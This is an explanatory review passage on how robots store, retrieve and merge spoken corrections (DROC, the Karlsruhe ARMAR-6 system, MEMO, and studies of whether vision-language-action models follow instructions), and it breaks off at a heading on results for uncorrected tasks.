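# Whether language corrections to robots persist and transfer across tasks

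## What it means for a robot to keep a correction

A language correction is what a person says or types to a robot, during or after an attempt at a task, about what the robot should have done differently, such as "open the drawer first" or "a bit to the right". Many research robots can act on a correction while they work, but most lose it when the task ends, so the person has to repeat it next time. *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in earlier systems, which follow a correction without learning from it and so repeat the error.

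The usual way to fix a robot's behavior after it leaves the laboratory is to guide its arm by hand or steer it remotely through the right motion. That takes equipment, skill and sometimes physical strength. If a few words changed the robot's behavior for good, most owners could teach it by talking. But a robot that keeps what people tell it can also apply an old correction where nobody wanted it, and its builder has to worry about that as much as about forgetting.

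### Scissors and a drawer

Zha, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections*, give an example that illustrates most of the problem. A person tells a one-armed robot to put the scissors in the top drawer, which is closed. The robot goes for the scissors, which would leave it with no free gripper to open the drawer, and the person interrupts, "You should open the drawer first." The robot makes a new plan and reaches for the handle, but the gripper misses it. The person says, "Move a little bit to the right," and then, "a bit more".

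"You should open the drawer first" is a plan-level correction, which concerns the order or choice of steps, or a preference or constraint that the plan has to respect. "Move a little bit to the right" is a skill-level correction, which concerns how the robot carries out one step. The system needs to know what plan the robot was following to interpret the first correction, and whose right the speaker means to interpret the second. Zha and colleagues noticed that people tend to speak from the object's point of view, so "move forward a bit", said while the robot is opening a drawer, means toward the drawer. To interpret "a bit more", the system also needs a record of the last movement.

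What happens to a correction next depends on the policy, which is whatever turns the robot's instruction and observations into actions. Two kinds of policy matter for this subject.

One kind of robot controller is a language model that plans and writes code. It splits "put the scissors in the drawer" into steps such as "open the drawer" and "pick up the scissors", and writes a short program for each step out of ready-made functions. In a sample program by Zha and colleagues, opening a drawer takes seven lines: look up a grasp pose, open the gripper, move there, close the gripper, read the current position, compute a point some pull distance back, and move to it. In such a system, a plan-level correction changes the list of steps, and a skill-level correction changes a number or a line in a program.

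The other is a neural network that maps camera images and an instruction to motor commands, and its current form is the vision-language-action model, or VLA. Developers take a model already trained on images and text from the web and train it further on recorded robot motion. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, Kadam and Parsa (2026) put most recent VLAs at 3 to 7 billion parameters. In the plainest designs, whatever the network has learned about drawers is spread across its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so there is no list of steps to reorder or pull distance to edit.

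Robot systems in 2026 often combine a planning model with a VLA. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a reasoning model that plans tasks lasting several minutes and directs a VLA that produces the movements. Google DeepMind followed it in November with a VLA that *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes as the company's most capable. The code-writing approach has also advanced. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) shows a general-purpose model setting a fallen mug upright and putting a napkin in it by calling functions such as "grasp" and "place".

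### Persistence, transfer, reach and unwanted carryover

A robot can keep a correction in several senses, and in practice it can do so in one sense but not another. In this section, a situation means an instruction together with the robot, the objects and the layout in front of it.

- Persistence: the correction still changes the robot's behavior when the same situation returns later, without anyone repeating it.
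- Transfer: the correction improves behavior on layouts, objects or tasks other than the one the person corrected. Held-out tasks, on which nobody gave corrections, are the way to measure it.
- Reach: the set of later situations to which the system applies the correction.
- Unwanted carryover: the correction changes behavior in situations for which the person did not mean it.

A correction's reach, R, is the set of situations in which the robot applies it, and M is the set the person had in mind. Unwanted carryover occurs in situations that are in R but not M, and the person has to repeat the correction in situations that are in M but not R. Even where R and M overlap, the correction may not transfer, because a robot can apply it to a second drawer and miss the handle by more than it did before. A builder can make R as large as they like, for instance by putting every stored remark into every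 prompt, without gaining any transfer. M is hard to determine because it exists only in the person's head, and a four-word remark seldom specifies it.

Suppose the robot has finally put the scissors away, and the next morning they are on the table again and the drawer is closed.

Suppose the system saved the workbench coordinates where the gripper finally caught the handle. The drawer now opens on the first try. If somebody then pushes the cabinet ten centimeters along the bench, the gripper closes at the old position and misses the handle. The correction has persisted, but it has not transferred to the cabinet's new position.

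A correction can also transfer to a new object and then be lost. Right after the scissors task, the person asks the robot to put a roll of tape in the same drawer, which is closed again. The conversation still contains "You should open the drawer first", so the language model plans to open the drawer before it picks up the tape. Overnight someone restarts the program, which erases the conversation, and in the morning the robot reaches for the scissors with the drawer closed. Any claim that a correction persists therefore needs to specify whether it lasts past the end of the attempt, a restart, or the next round of training.

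A third system turns "a little to the right" into a shift that it adds to every grasp. It now catches the handle it used to miss, but misses the scissors it used to pick up. This is persistence with unwanted carryover and no transfer. A fourth system stores the rule "open the drawer before picking anything up". The rule helps with the tape and with a second drawer across the room, but when the person asks for the scissors on the table, the robot opens a drawer first. The same stored rule causes both transfer and unwanted carryover, and a test that used only drawer tasks would show the transfer but not the carryover.

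The survey *In-Context Learning for Robots* (September 2026) says a repair should change the decision it addresses while preserving the task requirements outside the correction's scope. It adds that different lessons need different reset rules. In an assembly cell, a changed connector or tool can invalidate what the system has learned about how the parts respond to its movements, while the order of assembly stays valid. Similarly, two corrections given to the drawer robot within a minute can go out of date at different times. If the robot gets a new gripper, the adjustment to the handle grasp may no longer work, but "open the drawer first" still applies. A second arm would instead remove the reason for opening the drawer first, but the grasp adjustment might still work as well as before.

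### Why the words alone are not enough

The simplest way to keep a correction, storing the sentence and showing it to the robot next time, can send the robot the wrong way. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the goal is to the robot's left, the robot drifts the wrong way, and the user says "Move to the left." In a new situation the goal is on the right, so a robot that follows the stored sentence literally moves away from the goal.

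A skill-level correction is hard to reuse because it describes a difference. If the gripper is at position x and the goal is at position g, "left" gives the sign of g − x at the moment of speaking, and "a little" gives a rough size. Both x and g can change before the next attempt. The goal's position relative to an object, such as a grasp point measured from the drawer's handle, stays useful because the robot can use it to work out the new direction. The correction doesn't state that relative position, so a system has to infer it from the words, where the gripper and drawer were, and which movement finally worked.

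Plan-level corrections work better as plain text, but they have a similar problem. "You should open the drawer first" leaves out the reason, which is that the robot has only one arm. That reason also applies to cupboards and lidded boxes, and Zha and colleagues argue that the robot should learn that it has one arm and reuse this constraint when it plans later tasks. Following the correction literally can also add unnecessary steps, for example when the drawer is already open.

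Much of the work on keeping corrections therefore rewrites them before saving them. In this literature distillation means that a language model turns a correction and its context into a short reusable statement, number or piece of code. (Elsewhere in machine learning the word usually means training a small network to imitate a large one.)

Liu and colleagues use the "left" example to argue for changing the policy's weights rather than storing feedback as prompts. The example is decisive against storing only the sentence. It is a weaker argument against also storing the grasp point and a description of the drawer, so choosing between text and weights requires other evidence.

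### Why corrections vanish by default

Nobody designs a robot to forget. The loss follows from how the two kinds of policy work.

A language model responds to its context, the text that the system sends it with each request, including the instruction, some examples and the conversation so far. A correction affects the plan or the code only while it is part of that text. The context has a limited length, and Zha and colleagues point out that newer interactions overwrite older feedback unless the system saves it elsewhere. A longer context only postpones this loss, because a new session starts with a new conversation. The same researchers also found that the information the model needs gets buried when it is given the entire interaction history. Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, note that Code as Policies, an influential early code-writing system, writes its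 code from scratch for each instruction, so nothing from an earlier correction reaches the next task. They describe a general pattern in which a system uses a correction once and then in effect discards it, so people correct similar failures again in every session.

With a VLA the loss follows almost directly from the definition. In the notation that Kadam and Parsa use, such a policy is a probability distribution

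π(Aₜ | oₜ), with oₜ = [Iₜ, ℓₜ, qₜ],

where Aₜ is a short sequence of future actions, Iₜ the current camera images, ℓₜ the instruction and qₜ the robot's own state, such as its joint angles. Nothing from before time t appears on the right of the bar. The only place for "a little to the right" is ℓₜ. While the words are there, and if training has taught the network to respond to such phrases, the gripper moves right. The next day ℓₜ is "open the top drawer" again, the images look much as they did, and the weights are the same. The same inputs and the same weights give the same distribution over actions, and the gripper misses the handle as often as it did before anyone spoke.

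Kadam and Parsa report that most VLAs keep no history. Only a minority of the 22 models they compare do, and most of those are for navigation. Developers leave history out because long histories take a lot of computation to process, and because a policy trained on them can learn to rely on cues that do not cause the correct action. The memory that does exist is short. One system, MemER, saves selected camera frames and can handle tasks that need several minutes of recall, but the survey lists going from minutes to hours as an open problem. The case of a drawer that someone closes overnight would require recall over many hours.

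Chen and colleagues go further and write that VLAs have no mechanism for incorporating a free-form correction during deployment. That is fair for the two VLAs they tested, π0 and π0.5, but too strong for VLAs in general. In Hi Robot, one of the systems in Kadam and Parsa's survey, a high-level model takes in a live correction and issues a revised step to a VLA underneath. Accepting a correction this way changes the robot's current behavior but does not by itself affect what it does later.

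Robots are not routinely retrained after a correction. Chen and colleagues estimate that adapting a VLA with 7 billion parameters takes hours on dedicated graphics processors, even with only a thousand demonstrations, which is too long to be practical for a single correction.

### Three ways to keep something

If a robot's weights and inputs determine its behavior, a correction can affect what it does later only by changing its weights or its later inputs.

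To change the inputs, a system needs a retrieval memory, a store outside the policy from which it copies the entries it judges relevant into the language model's prompt. DROC, a system by Zha and colleagues, works this way. To change the weights, a system needs fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing policy. The recorded episode is unsuitable for this as it stands because it shows the robot making the mistake, so OLAF, a system by Liu and colleagues, first relabels it by replacing the actions that led up to the correction with better ones.

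A third approach, meta-learning, takes place before anyone corrects the deployed robot. A policy trains on many tasks so that it learns how to adapt to a new one from a few corrections. *Guiding Policies with Language via Meta-Learning* (Co-Reyes, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) describes an early example, GPL. Meta-learning can make each correction more useful, but by itself it does not make any particular correction persist, because the policy starts every new task with an empty history of corrections.

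| Option | What the system keeps | Where | What a later task receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| External memory | The correction, usually in distilled form: a rule, a number or a piece of code | A store outside the policy | The entries that the system judges relevant, as extra text in the prompt |
| Changed weights | The effect of the correction on the robot's actions, without the words | The policy's own weights, after fine-tuning | A policy that acts differently from the first movement, with no extra input |
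| A trained ability to follow corrections | Skill at using corrections in general, and no particular correction | The policy's weights, from training on many tasks beforehand | A policy that should improve quickly once someone corrects it again |

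## Storing corrections as text and retrieving them later

Zha and colleagues built DROC (Distillation and Retrieval of Online Corrections) for exchanges like the one about the scissors and the drawer. It has all the parts a text memory needs and involves no training. GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, makes the decisions in response to written prompts, so a builder can read the prompts to see what the system keeps and when it uses it.

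The goal is to need fewer corrections over time. If Jₖ is the number of corrections a person has given by the end of the k-th task, Zha and colleagues want to minimize the mean over N tasks:

J̄ = (J₁ + J₂ + … + J_N) / N

A robot that needs nine corrections to open a drawer and forgets them all will average nine corrections per task, however often it repeats the task. If it needs nine, then three, then none, the average over the three tasks is four. This average is easy to collect, but it can fall because the robot remembers corrections, responds better to each one, or makes a better first attempt.

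### How DROC responds to a correction

DROC splits the work of a code-writing controller between a planner and a skill composer. The planner's prompt contains some solved examples, the state of each object and a numbered list of constraints. The first two constraints are always that each step may handle only one object and move the gripper once, and that if an instruction is ambiguous, the planner should check whether another constraint settles it. Corrections add more constraints to the list. In a sample prompt, the third constraint is that tableware goes in the top drawer. The instruction is "put the spoon into the drawer", and the top drawer is closed while the bottom one is open. The planner's plan is to open the top drawer, put the spoon in and close it, although using the open drawer would have been less work.

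The object states are also stored as text. Zha and colleagues found that open-source image-description models were sensitive to camera viewpoint and object position, so GPT-4 updates the list of states itself after each step. If someone closes a drawer by hand, the list will still show it as open.

The skill composer writes programs such as the seven-line one for opening a drawer. Its prompt has a line for "task-related knowledge", and information on that line, such as a pull distance, can become a parameter of the program. The system reuses an old correction by adding it to this line or to the planner's list of constraints.

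When a person interrupts, GPT-4 first classifies the correction as plan-level or skill-level. For a plan-level correction, the planner receives the person's words, the current step and the original plan, and writes a new plan. For a skill-level correction, GPT-4 also identifies which part of the interaction history the words depend on. The prompt offers three options, each with an example. "Keep going" depends on the last interaction, "Now you can continue" on the initial one, and "Move right a little bit" on neither. GPT-4 is given only the correction for this choice, because Zha and colleagues found that the words alone are usually enough. The relevant history then goes into the request for new code, the robot runs the code, and the cycle repeats until the person is satisfied. Zha and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed set of options covers most, but not all, of what their users said.

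### What goes into the store

At the end of each step or plan, DROC gives GPT-4 the full log and asks it to extract reusable knowledge. GPT-4 first reasons about which kinds of information would help with similar tasks, then extracts the values. Plan-level entries are sentences stating, for example, that the scissors cannot go in a full drawer, that the robot can grasp only one thing at a time, or that the user prefers milk to Coke. Skill-level entries are mostly parameters, such as a gripper pose or a pull distance, along with the object's label and visual features. DROC files each entry under the name of the task.

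As the pushed cabinet showed, a gripper pose saved in workbench coordinates soon goes out of date. Two conventions in DROC help with this, as an example with invented numbers shows. Positions on the bench are in centimeters, with x pointing away from the robot and y to its left. A drawer faces the robot. Its front is w = 40 wide and centered at c = (60, 10), with a round knob a little to the right of the center. The gripper closes at the center and misses. After the corrections "Move a little bit to the right" and "a bit more", it catches the knob at (60, 6).

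Storing "shift by 4 toward smaller y" would be little better than storing (60, 6), because it fails as soon as the cabinet turns. DROC instead prompts GPT-4 to consider whether the person is speaking in the object's frame, and supplies geometric properties such as the drawer's normal vector, the direction in which its front faces. It also scales vague distances like "a little bit" to the size of the object. If the entry follows both conventions, the grasp point is

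g = c + f · w · r,

where r is a unit vector pointing to the right along the drawer's front, as seen by someone facing it. The only number the correction taught is f, which here is 4/40 = 0.1.

A second cabinet, on the left side of the bench, faces right and has a drawer 30 cm wide centered at (40, 50). The normal vector gives r = (1, 0), so the grasp point is (43, 50). The old shift toward smaller y would have sent the gripper to (40, 46), four centimeters to the side of the drawer's center. The camera measures the center c, width w and direction r each time, so the stored number only has to correct for what the camera missed.

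### Retrieving the entry for a different handle

DROC searches its stored entries in two stages. First, GPT-4 receives the names of the earlier tasks and the new one, and picks the earlier tasks in the same category. In the sample prompt, "Pick up the spoon" matches "Pick up the scissors" and "Pick up the yellow marker", but not "Open the top drawer" or "Put the mug on the shelf". DROC then compares the new object's appearance with that of the objects in the selected tasks and retrieves the entry with the closest match. It uses DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, for this comparison because shape and state usually matter more than surface texture for handling an object. If the object's name contains a visual clue, as in "white drawer", another model, CLIP, can compare the name directly with the stored visual features.

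Suppose the drawer on the left has a horizontal bar where the first one had a knob. The store contains only one opening task, so DROC retrieves that task's entry. Zha and colleagues describe no minimum similarity for retrieval. The stored pull distance is probably still usable, and the grasp point lands on the bar if the bar is more than a few centimeters long. But the stored pose closes the fingers from the left and right, which suits a knob, while a horizontal bar needs them above and below. The person has to correct the grasp, and DROC saves a second entry.

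The next drawer is gray and also has a bar. Both entries pass the category stage because both tasks involve opening drawers, so the system uses images to choose between them. Zha and colleagues use a similar example, a gray drawer with a horizontal handle, to explain why text alone cannot pick the right experience. The robot may therefore need a correction or two the first time it encounters a new type of handle, and should need fewer after that.

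Retrieving corrections by similarity has limits. Zha and colleagues note that some tasks depend on geometry or physical properties that neither an object's name nor its appearance captures. For example, a drawer that sticks looks the same as one that slides freely.

DROC does not apply this filter to robot constraints and user preferences. It treats them as shared across tasks and can always retrieve them, so in principle they can affect every later task. They could do harm if GPT-4 fails to ignore the ones that don't apply.

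### What the DROC experiments measured

The tests used a real Franka Emika Panda arm on a tabletop. The researchers tested skill-level corrections on five tasks: opening a drawer, putting scissors in it, putting tape in it, picking up objects, and hanging a cup on a rack. They ran three rounds per task, changing the object or its location between rounds, and averaged over six repetitions, except for the cup task, which they used to compare versions of DROC.

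In the first round, DROC needed less than half as many corrections as Code as Policies, which treats every correction as a new instruction. Zha and colleagues take this as evidence that DROC responds better to corrections. DROC then needed few or no corrections after two rounds, while a version that started with no history needed more at the outset. These results are more relevant to memory. Since each round changed the setting, the decline shows that corrections persisted and transferred to new positions and objects, though mostly within one kind of task. In a separate condition, knowledge from putting scissors in a drawer also reduced the corrections needed for putting tape in one.

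The project page for *DROC* (Zha, Cui and colleagues) lists the corrections saved on individual pairs of tasks. Going from the middle drawer of a white cabinet to the top drawer of a gray one saved six corrections, and moving the same white drawer saved five. Picking up a spoon after learning on a pen saved only one. Each saving is the drop in corrections from a training task to a test task, so part of it could come from the test task being easier. Teaching the robot to hang a cup took ten corrections for a flipped cup and 24 for an upright one, which needs a different motion. For a new, green, flipped cup, DROC retrieved the entry for the flipped cup despite the distracting color, but the page lists a saving of only one correction.

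Seven scenarios tested plan-level corrections, each with a training task and a test task to which the same lesson applies. The comparison system also had a memory, but it retrieved the saved plans without distilling anything from them.

| Type of lesson | Example of a training task, the lesson and a test task | Corrections on test tasks, DROC | Corrections on test tasks, saved plans only |
|---|---|---|---|
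| User preference | Put scissors in drawer; stationery goes in the white drawer; clean the table | 0.5 | 1 |
| Feasibility of the plan | Heat the milk in the fridge; the robot has only one hand; slice the carrot | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Common sense | Put shoes on rack; same types of clothing go together; sort clothes into the shelf | 0 | 1.5 |
| Scene information | Place book on shelf; the white shelf is full; put DVD on shelf | 0.5 | 1.5 |

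A saved plan for heating milk may show the robot freeing its hand before opening the fridge, but the model has to work out why before it can apply the plan to a task with a carrot. The sentence "the robot has only one hand" applies directly. This is a good reason to distill corrections into general statements, and the results all favor doing so. However, the plan-level test didn't include a system with no memory, so the results don't show how much DROC improves on one.

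The evidence is also thin. With three trials per scenario, each system made 21 test runs, and the differences are between half a correction and one and a half. Three of the researchers gave the corrections, with the same person giving all of them for a given task for consistency. They knew what the system could interpret, whereas ordinary owners would probably be vaguer and contradict each other.

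Every test task was also one on which the lesson should help. Nobody asked the robot to make black coffee for a guest after it had learned that the user doesn't drink it. A system that applied every stored preference everywhere could have scored just as well, so the results say nothing about unwanted carryover. (Researchers have since tested an adaptation of DROC, which comes up under "Deciding how far a correction should apply".)

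Christie, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* that DROC also cannot add to the robot's original set of skills, because it only adjusts plans and parameters. Their own system merges many corrections into new skills, and it did better on unseen tasks than methods that only retrieve relevant feedback.

### Storing a corrected episode instead of a rule

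A rule like "the robot has only one hand" is compact, but a language model loses information when it reduces an episode to a sentence. In *Incremental learning of humanoid robot behavior from natural interaction* (2024), Bärmann, Kartmann and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology keep more of the episode by storing a rewritten transcript that shows how all of it should have gone.

The humanoid robot ARMAR-6 acts through a language model that writes Python one statement at a time. The model receives the result or error message from each statement before writing the next, and the person's remarks appear in the same log. When the person complains and says what to do next time, the model can call a function named "learn_from_interaction", which sends the log to a second language model. In response to three successive requests, the second model identifies the problem, describes what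 the robot should do better, and writes an improved version of the log. The system adds this version to its memory unless the second model found no problem or left the log unchanged, or the function call did not directly follow a human remark.

In one demonstration from the 2023 preprint *Incremental Learning of Humanoid Robot Behavior from Natural Interaction*, a user asked a robot for juice, got it, and then had to ask for a cup as well. The user told it, "next time, can you do this both at once? You have two hands". In the improved version shown in the log, the robot takes the juice in its left hand and the cup in its right before going to the person. The log entry contains no rule about using both hands, so the correction carries over only if a later request retrieves this example and the model imitates it.

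Retrieval uses only words. A sentence-embedding model turns each instruction I into a vector E(I), such that sentences with similar meanings have a large dot product. The system sums the vectors of the user's recent instructions, with I₁ the latest, and gives less weight to older ones:

e = E(I₁) + 0.6 · E(I₂) + 0.36 · E(I₃) + …

A stored episode's score is the largest dot product between e and any of its instructions. The 16 highest-scoring episodes go into the prompt. The search doesn't use images, so it could not distinguish a knob from a bar handle unless an instruction mentioned the handle.

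Bärmann and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation with blocks and bowls, taken from the Code as Policies tests. They ran each task ten times in random scenes without clearing the memory, and a person could step in to help. On the hardest set, six instructions that the initial examples did not cover, GPT-4 succeeded on its own in 85.0% of runs with learning (51 of 60) and 78.3% without (47 of 60). The older and weaker GPT-3.5 gained far more, rising from 43.3% to 70.0%, and the average number of interventions before a success fell from 1.29 to 0.28. Code as Policies succeeded in 35.0% of runs with GPT-4. HELPER, another system with a memory, stores successful episodes and reached 81.7%.

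Much of this gain is persistence across repetitions of the same task. Bärmann and colleagues also saw some transfer. For example, after a user told GPT-3.5 to put something right into the corner without any margin, it used the exact corner in other tasks. However, they say their numbers combine persistence and transfer.

When a correction repairs a language model's misunderstanding, a better model may not need it. When the robot was asked to help clean the top of a fridge, GPT-4 offered to bring a ladder as well as the sponge, while GPT-3.5 had to be told. A memory full of such repairs becomes less useful with every upgrade. But even with a better model, users will still have to say which drawer they want the scissors in. Corrections about preferences, and about the particular robot and room, are therefore the most worth keeping, but the simulation hardly tested them.

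One check supports rewriting corrections before storing them. When the system saved the original log with the complaint but without the improved version, it often repeated the old mistake, even though the complaint was in its prompt. The model seems to have copied the actions in the example and given less weight to the complaint that followed.

Results on the real robot were uneven, and all of them come from individual demonstrations. After the lesson with the juice, the robot used both hands for the same request and for "can you bring something to drink to the table?" It went back to one hand when asked for milk, and the user had to teach it again. The lesson about the ladder transferred well. The robot brought the ladder for the top of the dishwasher and the topmost shelf, but not for the kitchen counter, where nobody needed it.

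The most worrying case involved speed. A user told the robot that the route from the table to the workbench was safe and that it could go faster there. The system stored a correct example, but the robot still moved at the default speed on the next trip. After a sharper complaint, the system saved another correct example, this time with an explicit comment about the route. The robot then sped up between the table and the workbench, but also on a route to the workbench from a different starting point, which the user had never declared safe. It kept the default speed on routes to other places. The stored entry was correct and named the right route, so the unwanted carryover came from how the model used it, and a builder can't rule out such failures by reading the memory.

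In their work on the Karlsruhe system, Bärmann and colleagues left out cases where a grasp or other skill fails on the real robot. They warn that giving the language model access to coordinates would allow corrections like "move a little more to the left" but create many more ways to fail. DROC handles such corrections and compares objects by sight. The Karlsruhe system's transcripts, however, can preserve an order of actions across two hands that would be awkward to state as a rule. A builder could store both transcripts and rules.

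### Text helps only a policy that follows text

Both systems depend on a language model that reads the retrieved entry and writes different code because of it. Several results from 2026 suggest that adding a stored correction to a VLA's instruction will often have little effect.

In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language-action model (VLA) twice on the same data, once with the instructions and once with the instructions hidden. They compared the two versions on RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks, and on the four parts of LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark.

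| Test | Success when trained with instructions | Success when trained without them |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

Only LIBERO Goal gives the robot several possible tasks in the same scene. Elsewhere, the scene alone reveals the task. Lian and colleagues express this as an inequality, I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v). The left side is how much the instruction ℓ and the action a reveal about each other beyond what the scene v already shows. The right side is how uncertain the instruction remains given the scene. If a cabinet in the training data always comes with "open the cabinet", the right side is close to zero, and ordinary training gives the policy almost no reason to use the words.

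The table shows that a policy can do without instructions on most of these tests, but it doesn't quite show that trained policies ignore the instructions they get. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested that more directly on published models in *When Vision Overrides Language*. With the instruction left blank, average success on LIBERO fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 96.9% to 51.7% for π0.5, and from 94.2% to 18.5% for π0, so models differ a good deal in how much they use the words.

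Each model then received a new but feasible instruction in a familiar scene, roughly the situation a corrected robot faces. π0.5 carried out the new task in 13.2% of trials and did the old one instead in 60.9%. OpenVLA-OFT did so in 0.4% and 78.6%. In one set of scenes, removing the object from the old task raised average success on new instructions from 20% to 40%, so the familiar object had been drawing the arm away from the new task.

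*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds that VLAs do respond to instructions, but often through shortcuts, such as linking the word "red" to a downward movement wherever the red object is. Zhang, Li and colleagues found something similar in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) when they asked six VLAs for a different object in an unchanged scene. Three went where the scene's original task would have taken them. The other three, all from the π family, responded to the new request, but mostly by reaching for the place where that object had been during training. When the researchers moved the object, π0.5 closed its gripper on it in only 42 of 200 trials. The model could apparently locate the object, because its internal attention followed the object to its new position, but another effect of the same instruction pulled the arm back to the old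 one. Reweighting these two effects, without retraining, raised task success from 16.6% to 40.8%.

A stored skill-level correction works poorly under these conditions. "Grasp the handle a little further to the right" describes a small change to a learned motion, in words that may not have appeared in the policy's training data. Plan-level corrections can avoid this problem if a planning model sits above the VLA, as in Hi Robot. The planner can turn a stored "open the drawer first" into "open the top drawer", an ordinary instruction of the kind VLAs train on. The VLA must still follow that instruction in a scene that suggests a different action.

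Before adding a memory, builders can check whether a policy responds to language by changing the instruction in the same scene and seeing whether the arm acts differently. If it doesn't, more text won't help, and the problem has to be fixed in training. Lian and colleagues propose a training objective that rewards actions for carrying information about the instruction, which raised success on RoboCasa from 47.8% to 52.6%. They regard better data as the more fundamental fix, and recommend collecting demonstrations in scenes where several tasks are possible, so that the policy has to use the instruction to tell them apart.

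## Merging many corrections into general skills

The text memories described so far grow by adding entries. This works for a few entries, but a robot in a home or workshop will collect many more. In a 2026 experiment, 20 people gave a robot arm 224 corrections in about 12 hours.

Such a store becomes repetitive because people correct the same failure many times in different words. If users have corrected the Karlsruhe system twenty times while it was fetching drinks, all 16 episodes in its prompt can repeat the same lesson.

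Stored corrections contradict each other because the right skill-level correction depends on where the gripper was. Suppose the gripper approaches a drawer handle 3 cm too low, and a person says "go higher". A week later the cabinet stands on a lower base, the gripper comes in 2 cm too high, and someone else says "go lower". Both people are right, but if the system files their corrections under "open the drawer" without the gripper positions, the language model that reads them has to guess which to follow. Someone who had watched both attempts would conclude that the robot should measure the handle's height and move there, which works for any cabinet. Merging saves space, and it can also produce a general skill if it finds the rule behind the corrections.

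Two systems from 2026 try to produce such rules and code that follows them. MEMO (Memory Enhanced Manipulation), built by Christie and colleagues at Virginia Tech, gathers corrections from many people and merges them in the background. ARCHITECT, from Chen and colleagues' *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, can write a general skill from a single correction.

### How MEMO files a correction

As in DROC, a language model writes the code that moves the arm. A skill in this literature is a function with a few parameters, such as one that moves the gripper to a given pose and closes it. Christie and colleagues want corrections to lead to new functions, because a robot fails whenever a task needs a motion that its existing functions can't produce.

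MEMO works through a task one step at a time. When a person asks it to toast food, the model writes the first step as an action and an object, OPEN(toaster), looks up related saved entries, writes code for the step and runs it. The person can interrupt at any point to say what went wrong. The model paraphrases the remark before saving it, since people express the same idea differently and include details that won't apply next time. In one example, a user tells the robot to place its gripper at (0.5, −0.3, 0.2) to grab the handle, and the saved entry reads "move to the door handle".

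The model also looks for advice that applies beyond the current step. It might turn "you hit the table while you were moving" into the rule that the robot should stay a safe height above the table. MEMO stores all such rules under one shared global key, so the robot can use them whatever it is doing.

In one example from the prompts that Christie and colleagues published, a single correction about a cabinet that slides open in a straight line yields both kinds of entry. The advice to pull the cabinet's handle with a side grasp goes under OPEN(cabinet), and the rule that sliding doors need side grasps goes under GENERAL. Only the rule's wording, not its global key, restricts it to sliding doors, and the model has to follow that wording each time it reads the entry. The rule about staying above the table has no such restriction, so a robot wiping the table would have to ignore it.

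The same prompts instruct the model to leave numerical positions out of its paraphrases. This keeps outdated coordinates out of the store but discards useful measurements. MEMO would probably keep an offset like the one DROC could save for a drawer's knob only in saved code.

When a step succeeds, MEMO's model turns the program that just ran into a template, a function with parameters in place of the coordinates, and keeps the direction of the grasp if that mattered. In a new scene, the robot writes new code using the template as a reference, so it isn't limited to replaying old motions. But MEMO counts a step as successful if nobody interrupts it, so it also saves a template when the person looks away or puts up with a clumsy motion.

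### Matching on the action and the object

Each entry has two vectors, one for the action and one for the object, which a sentence-embedding model computes from their names. Before the robot carries out a step, MEMO computes the same two vectors for that step and scores every entry by

r(q, v) = [λ₁ · cos(q_act, v_act) + λ₂ · cos(q_obj, v_obj)] / (λ₁ + λ₂),

where q belongs to the planned step and v to the stored entry. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If "oven" were the vector (1, 0) and "toaster" were (0.6, 0.8), for example, their cosine would be 0.6. The builder chooses the positive weights λ₁ and λ₂.

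Suppose the next step is OPEN(oven) and the store holds three entries. With invented similarities, the scores come out as follows.

| Stored entry | Action similarity | Object similarity | Score if λ₁ = λ₂ | Score if λ₁ = 3λ₂ | Score if λ₂ = 3λ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN(toaster) | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| CLOSE(oven) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| OPEN(bottle) | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

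When the robot needs to open an oven, weighting the action and object equally ranks advice about the toaster first, which is probably right, since both have a hinged door with a handle. Weighting the action three times as heavily moves advice about bottles into second place, although people open bottles by twisting the cap. Giving the object the extra weight instead ranks advice on closing the oven above advice on opening anything. A heavier action weight does help the robot find entries about "grabbing" or "picking up" when the planned step is "grasping".

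MEMO compares names, not images, so it gives a drawer with a knob and a drawer with a bar the same score if the model calls both "drawer". DROC compares photographs to handle such cases.

### Merging entries around code that worked

After the robot has finished working, MEMO clusters stored entries that share a key. A language model then condenses each cluster, such as 50 remarks about opening doors, into a list with no more entries or characters than the original. The model also receives any code template for the same action and object, and Christie and colleagues want it to drop advice that contradicts the template. They reason that the template comes from code that worked, so sound advice should agree with it.

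This would work well for the drawer handle. A template that moves the gripper to the handle's measured height makes both "go higher" and "go lower" unnecessary, so the condensed list can leave them out.

Other cases are less safe because a template records one success with one object. If the template came from a drawer with a knob, advice on grasping a horizontal bar, filed under the same OPEN(drawer), would contradict it and still be correct. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes this danger for merged memories in general. When a model summarizes many similar events, rare exceptions can disappear. For example, a summary could easily omit one remark about a drawer that sticks if forty others are about drawers that don't.

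The published pruning prompt is more cautious than the description in the paper. Christie and colleagues instruct the model to merge redundant advice, keep every "do" and "don't", and fully capture the motion in the template without omitting any feature. The prompt doesn't mention contradictions, so whether conflicting advice disappears depends on how the model interprets these instructions. A builder who copies the method would be wise to compare the lists before and after, and to keep the original remarks so that somebody can undo a bad merge.

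The requirement that entries in a cluster share a key also limits how much merging can generalize. Advice about a toaster door and an oven door shares a cluster only if the model filed both under "door". Otherwise each gets its own list, and the robot depends on the similarity search to retrieve both.

### Results on tasks that nobody had corrected

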